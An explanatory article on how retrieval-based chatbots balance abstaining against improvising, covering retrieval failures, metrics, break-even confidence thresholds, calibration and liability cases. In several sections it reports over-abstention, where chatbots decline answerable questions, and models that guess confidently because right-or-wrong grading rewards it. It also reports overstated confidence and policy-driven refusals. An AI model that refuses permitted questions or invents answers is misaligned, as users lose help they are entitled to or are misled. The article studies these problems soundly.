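# Abstention and creativity settings in retrieval-based chatbots

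## How a retrieval chatbot answers, declines or improvises

A retrieval-based chatbot answers questions from a particular collection of documents, called its knowledge base, such as a company's manuals or a government's guidance pages. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages that look relevant to the question and gives them to a large language model to write the answer. Organisations build chatbots this way because a language model on its own lacks access to their private documents and sometimes produces hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

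When the knowledge base doesn't fully answer a question, the chatbot can abstain, which means declining to answer because the available evidence or knowledge is insufficient, or it can improvise, which means giving an answer that goes beyond what the retrieved passages support. An improvised answer may well be right, since the model can often fill the gap with what it learned in training. Developers can push a chatbot towards either behaviour, but there is usually a trade-off. A chatbot that invents less also tends to over-abstain, declining questions that it had enough information to answer.

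### One question through the pipeline

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) built three retrieval-based systems, for research, teaching and biomedicine, and describe how such systems work in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it too and fetches the closest passages, up to a number the developer has chosen. It may reorder them and drop some to fit the model's input limit. It then puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the question and the developer's instructions, and the model uses that prompt to write its response.

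*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) takes a real question through this process: what was the difference between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus of the Indian state of Gujarat in 2024–25? The knowledge base was a single 780-page financial report. It lists the deficit as Rs. 48,964.89 crore and the surplus as Rs. 18,942.94 crore (a crore is ten million), 47 lines apart in the same statement. The answer is Rs. 30,021.95 crore, which does not appear in the report.

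Splitting the report already causes problems, because it separates figures from their units. Most of the report is tables, and the header that gives a figure's unit is a median of 13 lines above it. Some headers specify crore and others lakh (a hundred thousand), so a figure without its header could be misread by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues split the text into pieces of about 800 characters, 67.4% of the pieces with figures had no unit. A splitter that copied the headers into each piece nearly eliminated this problem, but more than a quarter of the pieces with figures still had no year.

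The search then returned the eight closest passages, each about 2,000 characters long. In the pilot runs, no set of eight contained both figures. Thousands of similar rows were candidates for those eight places.

Many systems then apply a relevance filter, which discards retrieved passages that score too low for relevance to the question. Even if the search had found both figures, a strict filter could have removed one that scored poorly.

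The model replied that the fiscal deficit was not in the passages it received. This was correct given those passages, but for the user it was over-abstention, because the knowledge base held everything needed to answer. A study that evaluates the model against its passages will score the reply as correct, while one that evaluates the whole system against its documents will score it as a failure.

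Some systems also check the finished answer before the user sees it. Tamang and colleagues used such a check to grade answers, requiring every figure to appear in text the system had retrieved. The rule sensibly guards against invented numbers, but a developer who applied it literally to screen answers would block the correct answer to the Gujarat question, since Rs. 30,021.95 crore appears nowhere in the report.

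### How an answer goes missing

Sometimes the knowledge base doesn't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG products by giving each the same 1,000 documents and asking 1,000 factual questions, three times each. For 18 of the questions, the collected document did not contain the answer, which made 54 trials per product where the correct response was to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 9 of these trials, OpenAI's in 12 and Google's Gemini product in 53. But across all the questions, the three were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97% to 98%.

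Of Gemini's 53 improvised answers, 33 were factually correct, so a study that counts only false statements would miss them. Do Rosario and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model would have no memory to fall back on when asked about a company's private contracts. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai. Their 18 questions are too few to separate the two cautious products from each other, but the gap between those two and Gemini is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. A lack of guidance does not explain it either, because Gemini's instructions included wording for declining, whereas a technical limit kept such wording out of CustomGPT.ai's.

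Preparing documents for search can also remove or corrupt the answers in them, and no search method can repair that damage. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split encyclopedia passages into pieces of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded very short leftovers, which destroyed the answers to 23 of 500 questions. Pieces of 140 tokens lost only 3. In the Gujarat report, the conversion from PDF to text separated some decimal points from their digits, so that an interest rate of 11.00 per cent became 1100.

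Search often misses the needed evidence when many passages look alike. Over 51 questions on the Gujarat report, embedding search missed it 13 times, and the chatbot declined 11 questions whose answers were in the report. Evidence is mixed on whether fetching more passages helps. When Tamang and colleagues doubled the number of passages from 8 to 16, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 35.3%. When Muthyam increased the number from two to five, search found the right source text for 83% of questions instead of 73%, but the share of exactly correct answers peaked at 48% with three passages and fell to 37% with five. Muthyam's model was small and old, with room for only about 500 tokens of input, so the decline is probably weak evidence about current models.

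A passage can also be lost after the search finds it, because a filter removes it or the system trims the results to fit the prompt. To the user, this looks the same as a search that missed the passage. A developer can tell the two apart only by logging what the search fetched and what the final prompt contained. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates this diagnosis by checking the stages in order, and it records a failure to extract the answer only when the final prompt contained all the required evidence.

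*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) measured that last failure, where the answer is present but ignored. It split medical questions into facets, the separate points that an answer has to cover. Models overrode the retrieved evidence with what they had learned in training on 28.4% of facets, compared with 7.0% where the evidence itself failed. Models can also decline to answer even when the prompt contains the answer. In a test in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) where every prompt contained the answer, refusals made up 24% of the failures of a model with 7 billion parameters.

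*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, meaning that someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from them alone. The leading models of 2024 handled sufficient passages well but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when passages were insufficient. Models were still right 35% to 62% of the time on insufficient passages, partly from memory, so blocking every such question would also lose those correct answers.

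### Five places to set the balance

Developers can act at five points:

- They can raise or lower the relevance filter, which decides how weakly related a passage may be and still reach the model.
- They can write an instruction for the case where the passages fall short, as Muthyam did with "If the answer is not present, say NOT_FOUND."
- They can change the temperature, a number that controls how often the model picks less probable words.
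- They can check the finished answer against the passages, or estimate its probability of being right, and withhold it below a chosen confidence threshold.
- They can train the model to decline, for example on data in which "I don't know" replaces its own wrong answers, one of the methods that Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) collect in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention.

Product menus seldom use these names. They offer "creativity" or "strictness", whose meanings vary by product. "Strictness" may be a relevance filter in one product and an instruction to keep to the documents in another, while "creativity" may mean the temperature or permission to go beyond the sources. These settings therefore don't form a single scale from strict to creative, and one that sounds right may not fix the problem. A low temperature, for example, makes a model stick to its most probable answer,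 which can be invented. When Do Rosario and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a product allowed it, the products still answered from 17% to 98% of the trials they should have declined.

CustomGPT.ai's tendency to decline seems to come from the search stage. It declined 289 times when the documents contained the answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. Stricter or looser wording in the prompt would probably have changed few of these refusals.

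### Outcomes and measures

A question is answerable if its answer is in the knowledge base or, where a study allows it, in the model's own knowledge. The chatbot can answer such a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. It can decline an unanswerable question, which is correct, or invent an answer. Wen and colleagues build most of the usual measures from counts of these five outcomes.

The answer rate is the share of questions the chatbot attempts to answer. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions the chatbot declines. Suppose a developer tries two settings on 100 questions, 80 answerable and 20 not, and counts every answer to an unanswerable question as an error.

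| | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 52 | 66 |
| Answerable: wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Answerable: declined | 24 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 18 | 6 |
| Unanswerable: invented answer | 2 | 14 |
| Answer rate, all questions | 58% | 92% |
| Error rate among answers | 10% (6 of 58) | 28% (26 of 92) |
| Over-abstention rate | 30% (24 of 80) | 2.5% (2 of 80) |

The permissive setting yields 14 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones. More than half of the 34 added answers are therefore wrong, compared with 28% for the setting as a whole.

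The better setting depends on how the developer scores the chatbot. If the developer adds up correct answers and correct abstentions, the permissive setting leads narrowly, 72 to 70. Wen and colleagues also list effective reliability, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and divides by the total number of questions. On that measure, the cautious setting leads, 46% to 40%. The developer has to decide how heavily to count wrong answers, based on how the chatbot will be used.

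The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions were unanswerable instead of a fifth, and the chatbot behaved as before on each type, the error rate among its answers would rise from 10% to 19% under the cautious setting and from 28% to 51% under the permissive one. A test set with hardly any unanswerable questions will therefore make a chatbot that never declines look more reliable than it is.

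Metrics with similar names can be calculated differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines the abstention rate as the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and equates it with "abstention recall". By this definition, the cautious setting scores 18 of 20, or 90%. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, the denominator of abstention recall also includes wrong answers to answerable questions, on the view that the model should have abstained there too. The same chatbot then scores 18 of 24, or 75%. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, reports an Answerable Attempt Rate, which leaves out the unanswerable questions. The cautious setting would score 70% on it, compared with an answer rate of 58% over all questions.

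Researchers also have to decide what counts as declining. "I don't know" clearly does, but a reply that disputes the question's premise is harder to classify. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treat pointing out a problem with the question as abstention, whereas *DeclineCraft* counts denials of the premise separately. A scheme with only "answered" and "declined" also has no category for partial answers, which give what the sources support and state what is missing. A partial answer may be the most useful reply available to someone asking about a benefit or a court deadline.

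### Refusal by policy

A chatbot may also refuse a question because its operator or developer has ruled out the subject, however good the evidence. After its launch in September 2026, the US government's America.gov chatbot first answered from federal sources that fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot then began to reply that it could not answer "political questions". However, Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the refusals were inconsistent and their cause was unknown.

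Better documents or a looser relevance filter won't prevent this kind of refusal. An audit should count it separately from abstention, since combining them would make a chatbot look unsure of facts it had available. The survey by Wen and colleagues similarly separates causes related to the query, the model's knowledge and human values, including safety and privacy.

Inside a model, the causes may be less separate. Itai and colleagues studied ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in a single element, such as a real novel and an invented one, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. When they added one of these differences to the model's activity while it was answering, it declined more often for the other causes as well as the targeted one. They used small models and altered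 the internal activity directly, which operators of deployed chatbots rarely do. Still, a developer who trains a model to refuse more subjects would be wise to check whether it now also says "I don't know" to questions it used to answer.

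## When a guess is worth more than "I don't know"

Whether a more permissive setting is worth its extra mistakes depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. The chatbot should decline when its probability of being right is below a threshold that we can calculate from this ratio.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is the better choice when p is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

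p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than "I don't know". A developer can also first choose a confidence threshold, t, and then set the penalty to t/(1 − t).

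In the earlier comparison of two settings, 41% of the extra answers from the permissive setting were correct. Accepting them therefore makes sense only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published a paper in 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. Chatbot researchers now call Chow's "reject" option abstention.

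Researchers write the rule on several scales, so compatible scores can look incompatible. Some give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a mistake, so at a threshold of 85% a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The best decision for each question is the same on all the scales. But a score of 0.65 may look respectable and still be poor if a system that never answered would have scored 0.75.

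### One hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot could attempt 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 75% chance on each of another 30, and a 40% chance on each of the remaining 30. The developer can let it answer all 100, only the two groups it is most likely to get right, or only the 95% group.

| | Answer all 100 | Answer the top 70 | Answer the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
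| Expected correct answers | 72.5 | 60.5 | 38 |
| Expected wrong answers | 27.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Score with no penalty | 72.5 | 60.5 | 38 |
| Score at L = 1 | 45 | 51 | 36 |
| Score at L = 3 | −10 | 32 | 32 |
| Score at L = 9 | −175 | −25 | 20 |

The best policy changes with the penalty, even though the chatbot's knowledge stays the same. At a penalty of 3, the two selective policies tie because the middle group's 75% chance of being right is the break-even point. At a penalty of 9, saying "I don't know" to everything would score 0, which is far better than answering everything and also better than answering only the top 70.

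The rule applies to each question separately, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy can misapply it. Suppose the penalty is 5, which puts the threshold at 83%. The top 70 answers are right 86% of the time on average and score 13 points, but they include the middle group, whose accuracy is well below the threshold. Dropping that group raises the score to 28.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

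Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models still make things up despite much work to stop them. They compare a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess, however slim the chance of being right. Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

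In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade chat responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

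*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models had no instructions about scoring.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate by 4.6 percentage points, but its rate of wrong answers was 56 points higher, so even a penalty of 0.1 per mistake would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5-mini still got more than half of its answers wrong, so at a penalty of 1 per mistake it would have scored below a system that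 declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no convincing answer. A company can create the same incentive in its own testing. If its developers choose prompts and relevance filters by the share of test questions answered correctly, they will prefer the more permissive setting, because its extra wrong answers won't count against it.

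### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams and in machine learning. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the test should state the penalty in the question itself. Their suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and goes on to explain that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

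They have two reasons for stating the penalty. First, people will never agree on one penalty for all uses, since an invented expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit. Second, when the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold model will each win on some tests, whereas a model that can read the penalty could adapt and do well on all of them. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule because a separate hallucination test would have little influence compared with the scores that companies advertise.

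Their 2026 experiment shows that the choice of scoring can determine whether a safety measure looks worthwhile. They ran SimpleQA on four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and added a simple check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. On GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. GPT-5's score would therefore fall on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero. At zero penalty, they used a version of the check that picked the better of the two answers.

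The evidence on whether models obey a stated threshold is much less encouraging. Kalai and colleagues found that the four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. The researchers told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points and asked them to answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence in deciding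 made a negligible difference. Several of the models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, such as GPT-5-nano, which may partly explain why the results are worse than those of Kalai and colleagues. The questions and prompt wording also differed.

Moon's experiment comes closest to the choices a chatbot developer faces, because it separates the threshold from the wording around it. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a 75% threshold in the prompt, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

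Abstention had little room to rise once it passed 90%, but that can't be the whole explanation. In four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points. Moon also told the 12 small models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but their choices still barely changed with the threshold.

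A sharp rise in "I don't know" after a change to the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot is applying the stated threshold. It may be abstaining more often only because the prompt offers that option. A developer can check this by running the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the answer rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. Larger models may well do better than Moon's. Models trained for the task may too, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one earlier training method left hallucination rates largely unchanged across thresholds.

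The alternative is to keep the threshold out of the prompt and have separate software apply it to each draft answer. Raising the threshold then never increases the answer rate. Whether it improves the score depends on how good the estimate is.

### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

The rule depends on the real probability that an answer is right, but the software has only an estimate. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers given an 80% chance of being right are right. The same standard applies to weather forecasts. It should rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast 80% chance of rain.

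A chatbot that overstates its confidence gives more wrong answers but withholds fewer correct ones. Suppose the chatbot in the 100-question example reports 99% confidence for the group it gets right 95% of the time, 92% for the 75% group and 78% for the 40% group. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so the chatbot should answer only the top 40 questions, but it answers 70. Expected wrong answers rise from 2 to 9.5, while withheld correct answers fall from 34.5 to 12. Users may well welcome the second change, but at this penalty the added errors outweigh it, and the score drops from 20 to −25. With a penalty of 3, the same chatbot would answer everything and score −10 instead of 32.

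A chatbot whose confidence is too low declines too many questions. If it reported 85%, 60% and 25% for the three groups, it would decline all 100 questions at the 90% threshold. It would make no mistakes but would withhold 72.5 correct answers.

In both cases the chatbot still ranks the groups correctly, so a developer can fix the confidence figures by testing it on questions with known answers and measuring how often it is right at each reported level. The software could then treat a reported 92% as 75%. This method, called recalibration, can't help if the chatbot reports much the same confidence for good and bad answers.

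Real models tend strongly to overstate their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, with a typical gap of about 50 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. They then applied the break-even rule to the models' reported confidence, instead of letting the models decide when to answer. At penalties of 10 and above, this reduced the losses of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The rule stopped many bad answers, but no model scored above zero because inflated confidence still let too many others through.

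Moon went a step further and recalibrated. The confidence estimate came from asking each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct, and reading off the probability it gave to each option. Used raw at a 75% threshold, these estimates led to a score of 0.65, on the scale where declining everything scores 0.75. After recalibration on labelled questions, the external threshold behaved as a threshold should:

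| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

By comparison, the prompt that offered "I abstain" led the same models to answer 7% to 9% of the questions regardless of the threshold. The external threshold gave clearly better scores at 50%, where the prompt made the models far too cautious. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of.

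This success depended on recalibrating with the same kind of questions as the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the 75% threshold let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than declining everything. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the models too cautious. A company that tunes its chatbot on clean, well-documented test questions will probably find that it answers too often, since customers will ask about things the documents cover badly. The company's labelled questions should come from real users where possible and include some that the knowledge base can't answer.

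Recalibration also depends on the number of labelled questions. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, the 75% threshold still scored slightly below always abstaining after recalibration with 100 questions. With 200 it scored slightly above, and using all 2,540 available questions raised the score only a little more. These figures come from short factual questions without retrieval, so they are at best a rough guide to how much labelling a document chatbot would need.

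### Would users leave?

The discussion so far has assumed that abstaining carries no penalty, which Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, considers unrealistic. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay carried by Live Science, Xing argues that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users used to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". A company that followed the advice of Kalai and colleagues would then lose customers to one that kept guessing.

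The break-even rule can account for this. If the chatbot loses A points for abstaining, it should answer when p is greater than (L − A)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. In the 100-question example, the chatbot should answer the top 70 questions and decline the other 30. Xing's objection defeats the case for abstaining only if a refusal harms the operator at least as much as a wrong answer does. That could be true of a consumer chatbot whose users rarely notice its mistakes. It is much less plausible for a benefits office or an airline, where a mistake leads to a complaint and a person who gets no answer can still phone.

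Declining 30% of questions isn't necessarily bad for users either. In the example, it prevents 18 of the 27.5 expected wrong answers but also withholds 12 correct ones.

Xing describes 30% as a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis of uncertainty in training data. That analysis concerns what a model can remember. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model should be expected after initial training to hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A knowledge base is meant to supply such facts, so a document chatbot's abstention rate will depend much more on how well its documents and search cover users' questions.

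Finding out whether people would leave requires tracking their behaviour over weeks or months, but research on expressed uncertainty has tended to measure more immediate effects. In 2024, for example, Kim and colleagues examined how a model's expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance and trust. Someone may decide not to rely on one answer and still come back to the chatbot the next day.

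Wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared dozens of phrases that might introduce an answer. People relied on the answer 92% of the time when the phrase was "I'm completely sure it's", 68% when it was "I'm fairly sure it's", and 0% when it was "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". A strongly hedged answer may therefore work much like an abstention, because people disregard it even when it is right. This gives Xing some support, since it suggests that frequent hedging would make a chatbot less useful. It also suggests that the confident style Xing says users want is risky, because people will rely on "I'm completely sure" whether or not the model has any basis for it.

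None of this shows how many refusals people will tolerate before they stop using a chatbot. OpenAI was willing to release GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, but those questions are deliberately obscure and few users ask mostly questions like these. Deployed services provide better evidence, and the British government measured user satisfaction in its GOV.UK Chat pilots. The form of the refusal probably matters too, since a link to the right office gives the user something to do next.

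Xing also argues that estimating uncertainty properly could need much more computing than companies have a reason to pay for, as Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports. The methods described here do require more computing. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one, and Moon's external threshold needs an extra query for each answer. This objection is more serious for a free service with hundreds of millions of users than for a chatbot that handles a few thousand questions a day, whose operator can probably afford the extra computing.

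### What a wrong answer can cost the operator

Some wrong answers cost a known amount of money, which gives a basis for estimating the penalty L. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page that stated the policy correctly.

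British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected this because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

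The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The false reply could have come from a language model, or from an outdated script that no confidence threshold would have caught.

The award still allows a rough calculation, assuming that a correct answer saves the airline a C$5 phone call and that customers call when the chatbot declines to answer. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim like Moffatt's, the average wrong answer costs about C$8, the penalty L is about 1.6 and the chatbot should answer when it is more than 62% likely to be right. If one in ten leads to a claim, L is about 16 and the threshold is 94%. Most wrong answers about baggage sizes will cost far less, and wrong answers about refunds are much more likely to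 lead to a claim, so a single threshold for the whole chatbot will be too strict for some subjects and too loose for others. The calculation also leaves out staff time, bad publicity and the customer's own losses, all of which raise the threshold.

Moffatt has limited weight as a precedent. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian legal publication National Magazine, observed that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

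On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion, holding Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries it generates from search results and displays above them. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

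*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) also mentions a recent study finding that AI Overviews regularly include claims their cited sources don't support, so the problem probably extends well beyond these two publishers.

Air Canada and Google both argued unsuccessfully that a careful reader could have checked the answer. An operator therefore can't rely on source links to protect it from liability for an improvised answer. The Munich case also shows that people other than the chatbot's users might bring a claim. Moffatt was a customer who had used the chatbot, whereas the publishers objected to statements about them that Google's system showed to other people. An operator that estimates its penalty from users' complaints alone would miss that kind of harm.

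## Microsoft's strictness setting for retrieved documents

A developer who uses a ready-made chatbot service usually can't enter a break-even probability and has to work out which of the service's less direct settings to change to shift the balance between answering and abstaining. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service that connects an organisation's documents to OpenAI's models, is a useful example because Microsoft has published a description of its settings and advice on changing them when answers go wrong. Microsoft is retiring the service, but other products have similar settings.

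### Six steps from question to answer

Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* lists what happens after a user asks a question:

1. A model turns the question and the conversation so far into search queries, which Microsoft calls intents.
2. The service searches the documents and collects a list of passages for each query.
3. It discards passages that fall below the strictness threshold.
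4. It reranks the remaining passages into one combined list.
5. It puts the top passages from that list into the prompt, along with the question, the conversation and the developer's instructions.
6. The model writes an answer with citations.

Strictness is the relevance filter in step 3. It takes a whole number from 1 to 5, with a default of 3. At 1 the service discards very little, and at 5 it keeps only passages that are very similar to the question. Microsoft doesn't give the similarity score behind each level, so a developer has to test a change from 3 to 2 to see how much difference it makes.

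The "retrieved documents" setting controls how many passages go into the prompt in step 5. The options are 3, 5, 10 and 20, with 5 as the default. Despite the name, each "document" is a passage of at most 1,024 tokens, unless the developer changes the size.

A third setting, inScope, affects how the model writes the answer in step 6. It appears in the product's menu as "Limit responses to your data" and is on by default. Microsoft says that with the setting on, the model "attempts to only rely on your documents", whereas with it off, the model adds its own knowledge to the documents' content.

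Because the strictness filter runs first, raising the number of passages can't recover one that the filter has discarded. Lowering strictness may let a passage through the filter, but the model still won't receive it if it ranks sixth and the limit is five. If only two passages get through the filter, the model receives two, even with a limit of five.

### A correct passage just under the cut-off

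Suppose a furniture shop runs its customer chatbot on this service, and a customer asks, "Can I return a mattress after I've slept on it?" The shop allows this within 100 nights, under a policy it calls its comfort trial. The scores below are invented, as are the cut-offs of 0.70 at strictness 3 and 0.60 at strictness 2.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Kept at strictness 3 | Kept at strictness 2 |
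|---|---|---|---|
| How to book a mattress collection | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a mattress for your sleeping position | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| The 100-night comfort trial (has the answer) | 0.69 | No | Yes |
| Pillows and toppers: no returns once opened | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| Fee for taking away an old mattress | 0.63 | No | Yes |
| Sofas: returns within 14 days if unused | 0.58 | No | No |

At strictness 3, the model receives two passages about mattresses, neither of which covers returning a used one. The chatbot over-abstains, as with the Gujarat question, and gives the service's stock reply, "The requested information isn't present in the retrieved documents."

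At strictness 2, the comfort trial passes the filter and the model can answer correctly. But the model also receives the rule on pillows and toppers, which covers similar products and points to the opposite answer. If it applied this rule to mattresses, it would wrongly tell the customer no and cite a real page of the shop's policy. It might also present the fee for taking away an old mattress as the cost of a return. At strictness 1, the sofa rule would pass too, probably with many other passages, and all of them would be candidates for the five places in the prompt, along with the comfort trial.

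The new level also applies to every other question. Suppose another customer asks about returning a headboard with holes drilled in it. The knowledge base doesn't cover this, and the closest passage is the pillow rule, which scores 0.64. At strictness 3, the model receives no passages and will probably decline to answer, as it should. At strictness 2, it receives the pillow rule and may base its answer on it. A developer who tests only the mattress question will see an improvement and miss this problem.

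If lowering strictness turned ten needless refusals into correct answers and four proper refusals into wrong ones, the shop's score would rise by 6 points with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, but fall by 2 points with a 3-point penalty.

### Why a relevant passage may not contain the answer

A similarity score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question. The page on booking a collection scores well because it is about returning mattresses, even though it doesn't cover whether a used one can be returned. The comfort trial page may use the terms "trial periods" and "exchanges" but never "return" or "slept on". Customers and policy writers often use different words for the same thing, and embeddings only partly make up for this.

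Similarity also can't show whether the passages are sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, because sufficiency depends on all the passages together. A filter that scores passages one at a time can't detect that the Gujarat question needs two figures from different places. Raising strictness can therefore leave the model with passages that are all on the right subject but don't answer the question.

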